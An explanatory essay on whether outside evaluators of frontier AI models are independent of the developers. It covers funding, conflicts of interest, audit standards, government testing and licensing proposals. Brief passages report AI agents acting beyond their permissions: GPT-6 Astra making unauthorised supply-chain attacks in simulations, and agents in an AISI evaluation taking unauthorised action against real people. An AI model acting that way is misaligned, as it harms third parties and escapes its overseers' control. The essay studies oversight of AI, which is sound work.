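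The easiest safeguard may be for evaluators to publish what access they were refused. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Even an evaluator that is reluctant to criticise a company's models can publish such a list, and readers can judge for themselves what the company didn't want it to see.

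## Who pays the evaluators, and does it bias them?

An evaluator that lists everything a developer refused to show it may still have reasons to judge that developer leniently. It may depend on the developer's fees or use the developer's models for free, and its staff may own shares in the company or hope to work there.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations. Several developers use the same outside evaluators, some of which take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The funding comes largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. There are probably more ties than the paper shows, since it includes only disclosed ones.

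### How each tie works

Fees are the most obvious tie. An evaluator that sells reports to developers needs repeat orders, especially if it has few other customers. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, a firm that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for two years running needs an outside review of that audit, and after five years it normally has to resign. An evaluator that relied on fees from leading AI developers would struggle to meet that limit, because it would need at least seven customers of equal size. METR, which has worked with more developers than most evaluators have, lists five.

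Whether free use of a model amounts to payment depends on what it is for. An evaluator can't test an unreleased model without access to it, so access for that purpose hardly counts as payment. Free credits for the evaluator's other research do, because it would otherwise have to buy them. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000 at retail prices, so a year of free use could be worth millions to an evaluator, though it costs the developer much less.

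A donor has no contract to enforce but decides whether to give again. Donors may also own part of the company the evaluator is testing.

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a personal stake in what a report on its models finds. Someone with $500,000 of the developer's stock would lose $10,000 if an alarming finding cut the price by 2%. Selling the shares removes that stake, but the evaluator may still have friends among former colleagues at the company or hope to get a job there. AI companies and evaluation organizations recruit from the same small group of researchers, and the companies usually pay much more than a non-profit can, so almost any good evaluator could later work for one.

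The wish to be invited back needs no money at all, and it affects every evaluator that depends on private access.

Some ties can make an evaluator too harsh. An evaluator that owns shares in Anthropic might gain from a damaging report on OpenAI. Donors who worry about AI risk may prefer to fund an organisation that keeps finding risks. So a critical report doesn't show that its writers were unbiased.

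### How evaluators support themselves

METR is funded by donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies. It used to be open to gifts from AI company employees, within limits, but now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier developer. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

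ARC Prize accepts money and computing credits from AI labs. In *ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation promises to name every donor and bars sponsors from seeing the hidden tasks. Staff and board members must stay out of decisions about a lab if they have shares, an advisory role, or a previous or pending job there. Three outside academics review the policy, but they don't check every result.

Recusal works when one person has a conflict, because someone else can make the decision, but it can't remove a conflict that the whole organisation shares. If a lab pays a noticeable part of ARC Prize's budget, everyone on staff has some reason to keep that lab happy.

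Other evaluators charge. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, and several developers are customers of the company that runs the Arena.

| Evaluator | Money from developers | Free use of models | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Yes, including for its own research | No gifts from frontier developers' staff; discloses remaining conflicts |
| ARC Prize | Donations | Yes | Names donors; people with a personal interest stay out of decisions |
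| Epoch AI | Fees for some evaluations | Credits from xAI in 2025 | Discloses sponsorship; kept the right to publish on Grok 4 |

METR's policy is the strictest on cash. But SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that refusing cash while accepting tokens worth millions isn't independence, since tokens are these companies' main product. The objection is fair for tokens METR uses in its own research. It is much weaker for tokens used to test the donor's own model, because paying for those would send METR's money to the company it is evaluating without making either more independent.

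### The AEF-1 standard

On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Early adopters of the standard included METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The standard includes a checklist, which METR filled in for its Frontier Risk Report.

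Two of its conditions deal with money and careers. Section 2.2 requires that the system provider, meaning the developer whose model is under test, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". More specific questions follow, including one about equity and one about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor.

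The standard therefore prohibits control but requires only disclosure of most weaker ties. An evaluator could presumably charge a developer a fee and still comply, as long as the fee didn't give the developer control.

In its open letter of September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum goes further for embedded evaluators. It wants frontier companies not to own them, govern them or have any other significant business with them.

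Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets narrower criteria. It rules out evaluators that own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The announcement names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, so it could easily meet these criteria. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's business customers, which would probably count as other significant business under the open letter's condition.

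In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose stricter rules for a future auditing profession. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships, and they want standard terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between the industry and auditing would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

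Cooling-off periods would lose valuable expertise in such a small field. The people who best understand how developers train and monitor their models have usually worked for one. A two-year ban on evaluating a former employer would protect independence, but much of their inside knowledge would be out of date by the time the ban ended. A ban on leaving an evaluator for a company it has just assessed would lose less expertise, though it could make it harder for evaluators to recruit staff.

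### Shared donors and former colleagues

The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's members aren't meaningfully independent. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between all three. He says that placing a non-profit between investors and evaluators doesn't remove the investors' influence, and that the public would never accept such an arrangement for oil or tobacco. He doesn't accuse anyone of faking a result.

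METR's published list of donors includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested in that round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that supports Epoch.

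SE Gyges describes indirect funding links between METR and Coefficient Giving. METR split off from the Alignment Research Center, which had a grant from Coefficient Giving, then under another name. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. SE Gyges suspects everyone understood that Coefficient Giving's money for RAND would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

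These links are real but vary a lot in strength. A donor who invested early may no longer hold the same stake, and Bak-Coleman expects to hear that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. METR also has many donors with no obvious stake in Anthropic, including The Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR could probably survive losing one foundation, but it would be in more trouble if most of its donors held the same shares or took advice from the same few people.

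Donors can also shape the field without influencing any single report. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety organisations that rely on wealth from Anthropic gradually lose the ability to call for constraints on the company, even if everyone involved is honest. If a foundation keeps funding the groups whose approach it likes, a harsher group may never grow large enough to run an evaluation, and the surviving groups' reports would contain no evidence of this.

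Bak-Coleman's example of staff moving between organisations is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a forum member, and was once a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. But in 2025 Hedley helped lead a public campaign against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company. A former employee may be loyal, hostile or neither, so readers need to know about the past job but can't tell from it which way any bias would run.

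Bak-Coleman judges whether a tie matters by a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Under that test, a tie matters if publishing its full details would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". METR wrote the test for staff who work on an assessment, and he extends it to donors. That is reasonable, since a donor's interests can matter as much as a junior researcher's, but METR hasn't broken its policy by not applying the test to donors.

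### The gaps in AEF-1

After the first post, people involved in the forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He answered with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which examines the standard's wording.

The question about jobs covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman objects that it misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and the wording supports this. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He gives three cases:

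- One evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No".
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

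But besides the specific question, section 2.4 has a general condition that covers potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and a job negotiation with the company under assessment is plainly one of those. METR disclosed the job talks in its own report, which Bak-Coleman links to, but anyone who read only the checklist would have missed them. The remaining question is why someone in job talks with Anthropic stayed on the assessment at all. ARC Prize's rule on pending employment would have kept that person out of decisions about testing Anthropic's models or publishing the results.

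He is also right that section 2.2 covers control only by the developer under test. A rival could control the evaluator without breaking that condition, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity the rival owned. His example is Goodfire, which is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's embedded assessments and which Anthropic invested in in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An ordinary minority investor usually has little say in daily work, but OpenAI has an obvious reason to care who owns part of a company working inside its offices.

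The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle ties to rival companies better. For their treatment guidelines, a tie to a company counts if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one under discussion. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Conflicts of interest through relatives are another gap in the checklist. In one of Bak-Coleman's invented examples, a company founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an organisation that evaluates the company. No specific question on the checklist covers this. The general condition arguably does, but only if the evaluator decides that a sister's shares are relevant. A checklist exists so that people with conflicts don't have to make that judgment alone.

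Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for failing to deal with future access and for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Disclosure can't do much about future access, because almost every evaluator would disclose the same thing. Donors' stakes are easier to address, because an evaluator could ask each large donor whether it owns shares in the companies under test and publish the answers or refusals.

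A few extra questions would close most of these gaps. The forum could ask about jobs, consulting and job talks over the past four years, and extend the control condition to competitors. Bak-Coleman's broader objection to shared donors would remain, because a checklist can't change where the money comes from.

METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. It can also cite its published work as evidence of independence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This finding was awkward for Anthropic, which sold shares to the public two weeks later.

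Anthropic had more direct ways to influence what readers learned. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it had redacted information that could help other AI developers. That may well be true, but the redactions also left readers to take more of METR's judgment on trust, which makes METR's independence matter more.

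### Does payment change what auditors find?

Some of the best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law requires many industrial plants to have an outside audit every year, and the plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's environmental regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system, and the rest kept the old one.

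Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent team repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole difference. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

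The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Repeat measurements alone may account for much of the effect. If an auditor falsified ten readings and each had a 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that none would be repeated is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Payment can also be associated with subtler bias. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and medical device studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard measures of study quality didn't account for the difference. It may partly arise because companies sponsor more promising treatments, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment. But a sponsor can also get a favourable result without falsifying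 data, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative.

This is probably closer to the danger in AI. Nobody has shown that an established outside evaluator invented a score to please a developer. An evaluator who wanted to avoid trouble could choose an easy scope, spend less time on elicitation or word a finding gently, and each choice would be easy to defend.

Single cases can't settle whether ties to developers bias evaluators. Epoch published a lower score for o3 than OpenAI, its funder, had announced, and METR disagreed with Anthropic in public. These cases show that evaluators sometimes publish findings unwelcome to a developer they have ties to, but a modestly biased evaluator could do the same. A better test would give several evaluators the same model, access and question, then compare the findings of those with strong ties to the developer and those without. With only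 a handful of evaluators, such a study could detect only a large difference.

### How far Gujarat carries over

The Gujarat auditors measured something that another team could measure again. Parts of an AI evaluation can also be remeasured, such as a benchmark score or the rate at which a monitor misses attacks. A judgment that risk is "low" can't be checked this way, but a second evaluator could draw its own conclusion from the same evidence, and readers would learn something from any disagreement.

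The law also required the plants to be audited. AI developers can usually choose whether to admit evaluators, so a company that dislikes its assigned evaluator can refuse to take part.

Random assignment breaks the link between a favorable report and the next assignment, even when there are few evaluators. If a lottery picks one of four evaluators for each yearly assessment of a developer, this year's evaluator has a one-in-four chance of being picked again next year, whatever it finds.

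Excluding evaluators who lack the right expertise or have existing conflicts would shrink that number quickly. If only two of the four can test monitoring systems, and one of them has a researcher in job talks with the developer, only one is left and there is no need for a lottery. More evaluators would help, and so would separate lotteries for cybersecurity, biology and alignment. In the meantime, repeat checks are the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. One evaluator could do the main assessment, and another could redo a random sample of it with the same access.

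### Choosing a remedy

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund. Each AI company would contribute, for instance, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million for a large company at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would have to rotate after a set period with one company.

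SE Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. If each cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, METR would cost about $17.5 million a year. Contributions from five companies at those rates could therefore support about three to fourteen organisations of its size.

A pool breaks the link between an evaluator and a particular customer, but the companies together still provide the money. If companies could leave freely, the pool's managers would have the same reason to avoid offending them that evaluators have now. Contributions should therefore be fixed for several years, and companies shouldn't control the board. The pool should also buy the tokens that evaluators use for their own research, or developers could keep rewarding favoured evaluators with free ones.

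Public money removes that dependence on the industry. METR already gets some from Britain and the European Union. But a government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, or may be one of their largest customers, and its budget can change after an election. Public grants are most useful alongside other sources, so that an evaluator can keep working if it loses any one of them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these ideas. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign audits as a neutral go-between, which would stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. The weak point is that joining is voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join.

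Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but on its own it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When those advisers had to reveal this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because the warning made exaggeration feel more acceptable. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Professional evaluators may behave better than these advisers because they have reputations to protect, but readers of their reports face the same difficulty in deciding how much to discount.

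Disclosure is more useful when it is specific enough to act on. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 25 earlier works on AI evaluation, recommends that each evaluation report identify the auditor and describe its resources and the integrity of the process. Funding disclosures should name the funders and give amounts. METR describes its free tokens as significant, and stating their retail value would let readers compare them with its donations.

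## What changes when a government runs the test or requires one?

A government can test models with its own staff, or pass a law that makes developers let someone else examine them. It doesn't have to wait for companies to join a clearinghouse. So far, governments have mostly done their own testing, with the developers' consent, and most legal duties are new or haven't taken effect.

### What a government institute can bring

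Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, is part of the government's science and technology department. In its first two years or so, AISI studied more than 30 leading AI systems. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

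A government can test models using classified knowledge, which private evaluators lack even when they get early access. Grading a model's answers about nuclear weapon design, for example, requires knowing the correct answers, which are secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, which no private evaluator could have done alone. But outsiders can't inspect the questions or the answer key. FrontierMath's hidden problems turned out to contain many errors, and even fewer people can check a classified test.

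Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither has to sell its next report to a developer.

### A simulated company network

AISI's most detailed recent test shows how a government divides the jobs. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for testing attacks, in this case the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence body, helped review the design.

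AISI's own cyber team ran three OpenAI models on the network, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models' cyber safeguards were switched off, and an outside tester normally needs the developer's help to do that. Scoring required little judgment because each model had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and obtain a particular piece of secret data as proof.

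EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model that succeeded less than about 78% of the time would have under a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so GPT-6.2 Astra's result is strong evidence of a high success rate.

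GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP story in Geo News, gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours. That was presumably its fastest run, so some readers will have mistaken its best result for a typical one.

### The setup error

AISI misconfigured the network, so from the start the models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

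All three models presumably had the same head start, so the error can't explain why the two Astra models succeeded and Sol failed. It does weaken the claim that Astra could have broken in from outside. The stage the models could skip might have been easy for them or might have stopped them.

The error matters more in this test than it would in most, because the test was meant to show whether a model could find a way in that the designers didn't know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that Zero Energy, unlike an earlier range, had no deliberately planted route to success. An accidental weakness at the start partly defeats the test's purpose, although the models still had to get past well-protected systems afterwards.

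The obvious remedy is to fix the error and rerun the test. Twelve more runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to about $2,000 in model use, a trivial sum for a government.

AISI deserves credit for publishing the error, since nobody outside could have found it. It also disclosed that the network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders, and that one Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Both gaps made the attack easier than it would be at a well-defended company. But the simulated network was tidier than most real ones, which often contain old and half-forgotten systems that help attackers. So it's hard to say how the models would do against an average company.

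### What the result says about OpenAI's own rating

OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out this level. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra then became the first of the company's models to reach it.

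AISI says its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second part of the definition well, because the models received only a goal and had to devise their own way to reach it. They are much weaker evidence for the first part, which concerns many real systems, because AISI tested one simulated network.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate it lower, but they are weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes. AISI acknowledges that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve a model's performance, so any of these might have helped Sol. The Astra models had already shown what they could do, so more help would not have undermined their results.

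A government test is most useful when a developer has rated a model's dangerous abilities too low. In this case OpenAI had already chosen a high rating, which brings extra safeguards and unwelcome attention, and the government agreed. We don't yet have an equally public case in which a government institute tested a model and told the developer its rating was too low.

AISI also published its findings almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's launch. Officials may have seen results much earlier, but customers had to decide whether to use the model before the findings were public.

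Zero Energy may not be useful for long. No model had completed an earlier, much easier AISI range until April 2026, and AISI told reporters that the speed of progress had surprised it. AISI expects to test other developers' models, but if those also succeed every time, Zero Energy will show only which model is faster or cheaper.

### Testing by invitation

British law doesn't require developers to give AISI their models. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has added agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A developer that dislikes AISI's findings could therefore stop cooperating, as it could with METR or Apollo Research.

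Some evidence suggests that AISI can publish bad news anyway. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model never exceeded its permissions in one of the company's own tests. Later that month, AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The tests differed, so both findings could be correct. OpenAI evidently kept working with AISI, because the December report covers a newer OpenAI model with its safeguards off.

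A government can apply pressure that a non-profit can't, even while calling its arrangement voluntary. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

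A developer would find it hard to refuse a voluntary test from a government that had just taken a rival's product off the market. That solves the problem of access but creates one of secrecy. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, especially if they concern weapons. It's much harder to justify secrecy about which parts of the testing the government does, what counts as a failure and what happens to a model that fails. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or because they were in a dispute with its developer. A company could also advertise that its model had been through government testing, and customers wouldn't know what that meant.

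### What governments want from the results

The government behind a public institute may have reasons to protect AI companies. In 2025 the British department that contains AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore the use of their models in public services. A damaging AISI report on either company's models could embarrass the ministers who signed those agreements.

National rivalry can instead push government testers towards harsh findings about foreign models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones and concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost and security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as evidence of American dominance.

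CAISI's measurements of DeepSeek's models may well have been right. The models are open-weight, so anyone can repeat the parts of the test that used public tasks. That makes CAISI's work on Chinese models easier to check than its work on unreleased American ones. Bias could still affect which models the government chooses to write about and how it describes the results.

An official could truthfully describe two findings from July 2026 as showing that China was behind or that it was catching up. A joint test by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed leading closed American models in cyber ability. AISI separately estimated that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By AISI's measurements, the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

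Governments may also want the dangerous abilities for themselves. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that both carries out cyber operations and defends against them. If a test reveals a new way to attack a common product, the government must choose whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the discovery for its own use. A private evaluator would rarely face that choice. There is no evidence that this conflict of interest affected the Zero Energy report, but it is a reason to set rules, before testing begins, for disclosing flaws.

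Government testers can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was running took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, changed its security, and in October published an analysis of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved that way. This was much better than hiding the incident, but the same institute ran the test, investigated the accident and published the explanation. A separate public body should investigate such cases, as happens after plane crashes.

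### Who must test, and who chooses the tester

Legal duties could make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill. This table compares Britain's voluntary system with the main duties in Europe and Illinois:

| Arrangement | Who must take part | Who chooses the tester | What the tester examines | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI testing | Nobody | AISI does the work | Models' abilities, behaviour and safeguards | AISI decides what to publish |
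| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it, for their riskiest models | Developer | Serious risks from the model | European Commission; sometimes a public summary |
| The Commission's own evaluations | Any general-purpose model developer the Commission investigates | Commission | The model, with deep access | Commission; no duty to publish in the draft rules |
| Illinois audit | Large developers of the biggest models | Developer | Compliance with the law | Developer in full; the state and public with redactions |

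The EU code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues note. A developer is exempt if, for instance, it has searched properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

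Developers that sign the code still choose their own evaluators. The code is therefore better at getting outside evaluations done than at preventing a company from picking a friendly evaluator.

The Commission's own powers go much further. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

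In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for these evaluations. According to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the draft would cover access to a model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission could also legally order a developer to switch off any logging that might track the evaluation, whereas creators of hidden tests currently have to rely on a developer's promise of zero data retention.

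Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomes these powers but finds several gaps in the draft. It doesn't set a minimum length for an evaluation or require the Commission to publish anything afterwards. It also doesn't make clear that evaluators can have a version of the model without safeguards, which AISI needed for Zero Energy. A regulator that tested only the public version might learn that the safeguards work without learning what a user could do by getting around them.

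The draft's rules on conflicts of interest are also weak. The Commission would have to consider an expert's ties to the developer, including contracts in the previous 12 months, but experts wouldn't have to declare conflicts. The EU's medicines agency looks back three years, and the EU's food safety authority looks back five. Uuk wants all experts to publish their interests and to wait 12 months after an evaluation before taking a job with a developer.

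Uuk would nevertheless let people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, because so few candidates are qualified. This seems reasonable if they don't work on their former employer's models, but his proposal wouldn't require even that during the transition.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York also regulate large AI developers, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

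The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the plan and otherwise complies with the law.

Checking whether a developer followed its plan is quite different from testing its model. An auditor could find that the developer followed every step and still not know whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The plan must describe how the developer uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing. A developer that makes modest promises may therefore pass the audit more easily than one that makes ambitious promises.

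The audit could still reveal a lot. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the job. The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls and explain any serious departures from the law. If a developer claims to monitor all its agents but leaves some out, the auditor has a good chance of discovering it.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But a company can hire a different auditor the next year. The law also required factories in Gujarat to get audits from firms they chose and paid, and those auditors hid most of the violations.

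The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report. It may redact the report for trade secrets, security and a few other reasons, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state normally gets only the redacted version while the developer keeps the full one, so Illinois officials have no means to check what the developer removed, even though the auditor has good access.

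### Would licensing the evaluators help?

An independent verification organisation would be a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. A state or federal agency would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work or lost its independence.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the American laws and bills on independent verification. California passed a licensing law in September 2026, but it doesn't require any developer to use a licensed verifier. Illinois requires audits but doesn't license auditors. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.

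Two federal proposals would license verifiers and require developers to be assessed by them. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would have verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department assess the largest developers every six months. A discussion draft from June would have CAISI license the verifiers. The draft would also override some state AI laws, so if Congress passed it, Illinois's audits might never begin.

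A licence alone wouldn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Suppose there are five licensed AI verifiers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If a developer could try all five and publish the best result, its chance of a pass would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. (This assumes that their mistakes are independent.)

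Connecticut's benefit for companies that pass strengthens this temptation. The June draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This might encourage more organisations to do the work, but it would remove one of the penalties for doing it carelessly.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an administrator, rather than the developer, assign verifiers and pay them from a pool of compulsory company fees. An arbitrator would make legally binding decisions in disputes over access. If a developer held back essential information, the verifier could report insufficient evidence, so the company couldn't pass by staying silent. Part of the pool would pay for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the first verifier could block.

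These rules would remove most of the control that developers have now. But verifiers would bid for the work, so they could avoid developers known for difficult disputes or complicated systems. They might do good business with easy clients while the riskiest developers attracted few bids. The administrator could prevent this by requiring every verifier to accept a share of the difficult assignments.

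Verifiers would also depend on whoever controlled their licences. Under the FRONTIER AI Act that would be the Commerce Department, which promoted American models over DeepSeek's and forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. A verifier might hesitate to contradict a department that could end its business. Kalkar and colleagues suggest the licensing body could sit outside government, like the American body that accredits engineering degrees. It would then need protection from the influence of the industry, which has the most money and expertise to offer.

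The proposal would give the public less detail than some evaluators already provide. The developer, the licensing body and any regulator or court that had to act on the findings would get them in full. Insurers, companies that use the developer's model and bodies settling disputes would get the parts relevant to them. The public would get only a structured statement of the result and its limits, along with anonymous data combined from many evaluations. METR and Transluce have kept the right to publish much more. A law should let verifiers publish their full reports with narrow redactions. Otherwise, licensing could produce many certificates with little information in them and displace the few informative reports that exist now.

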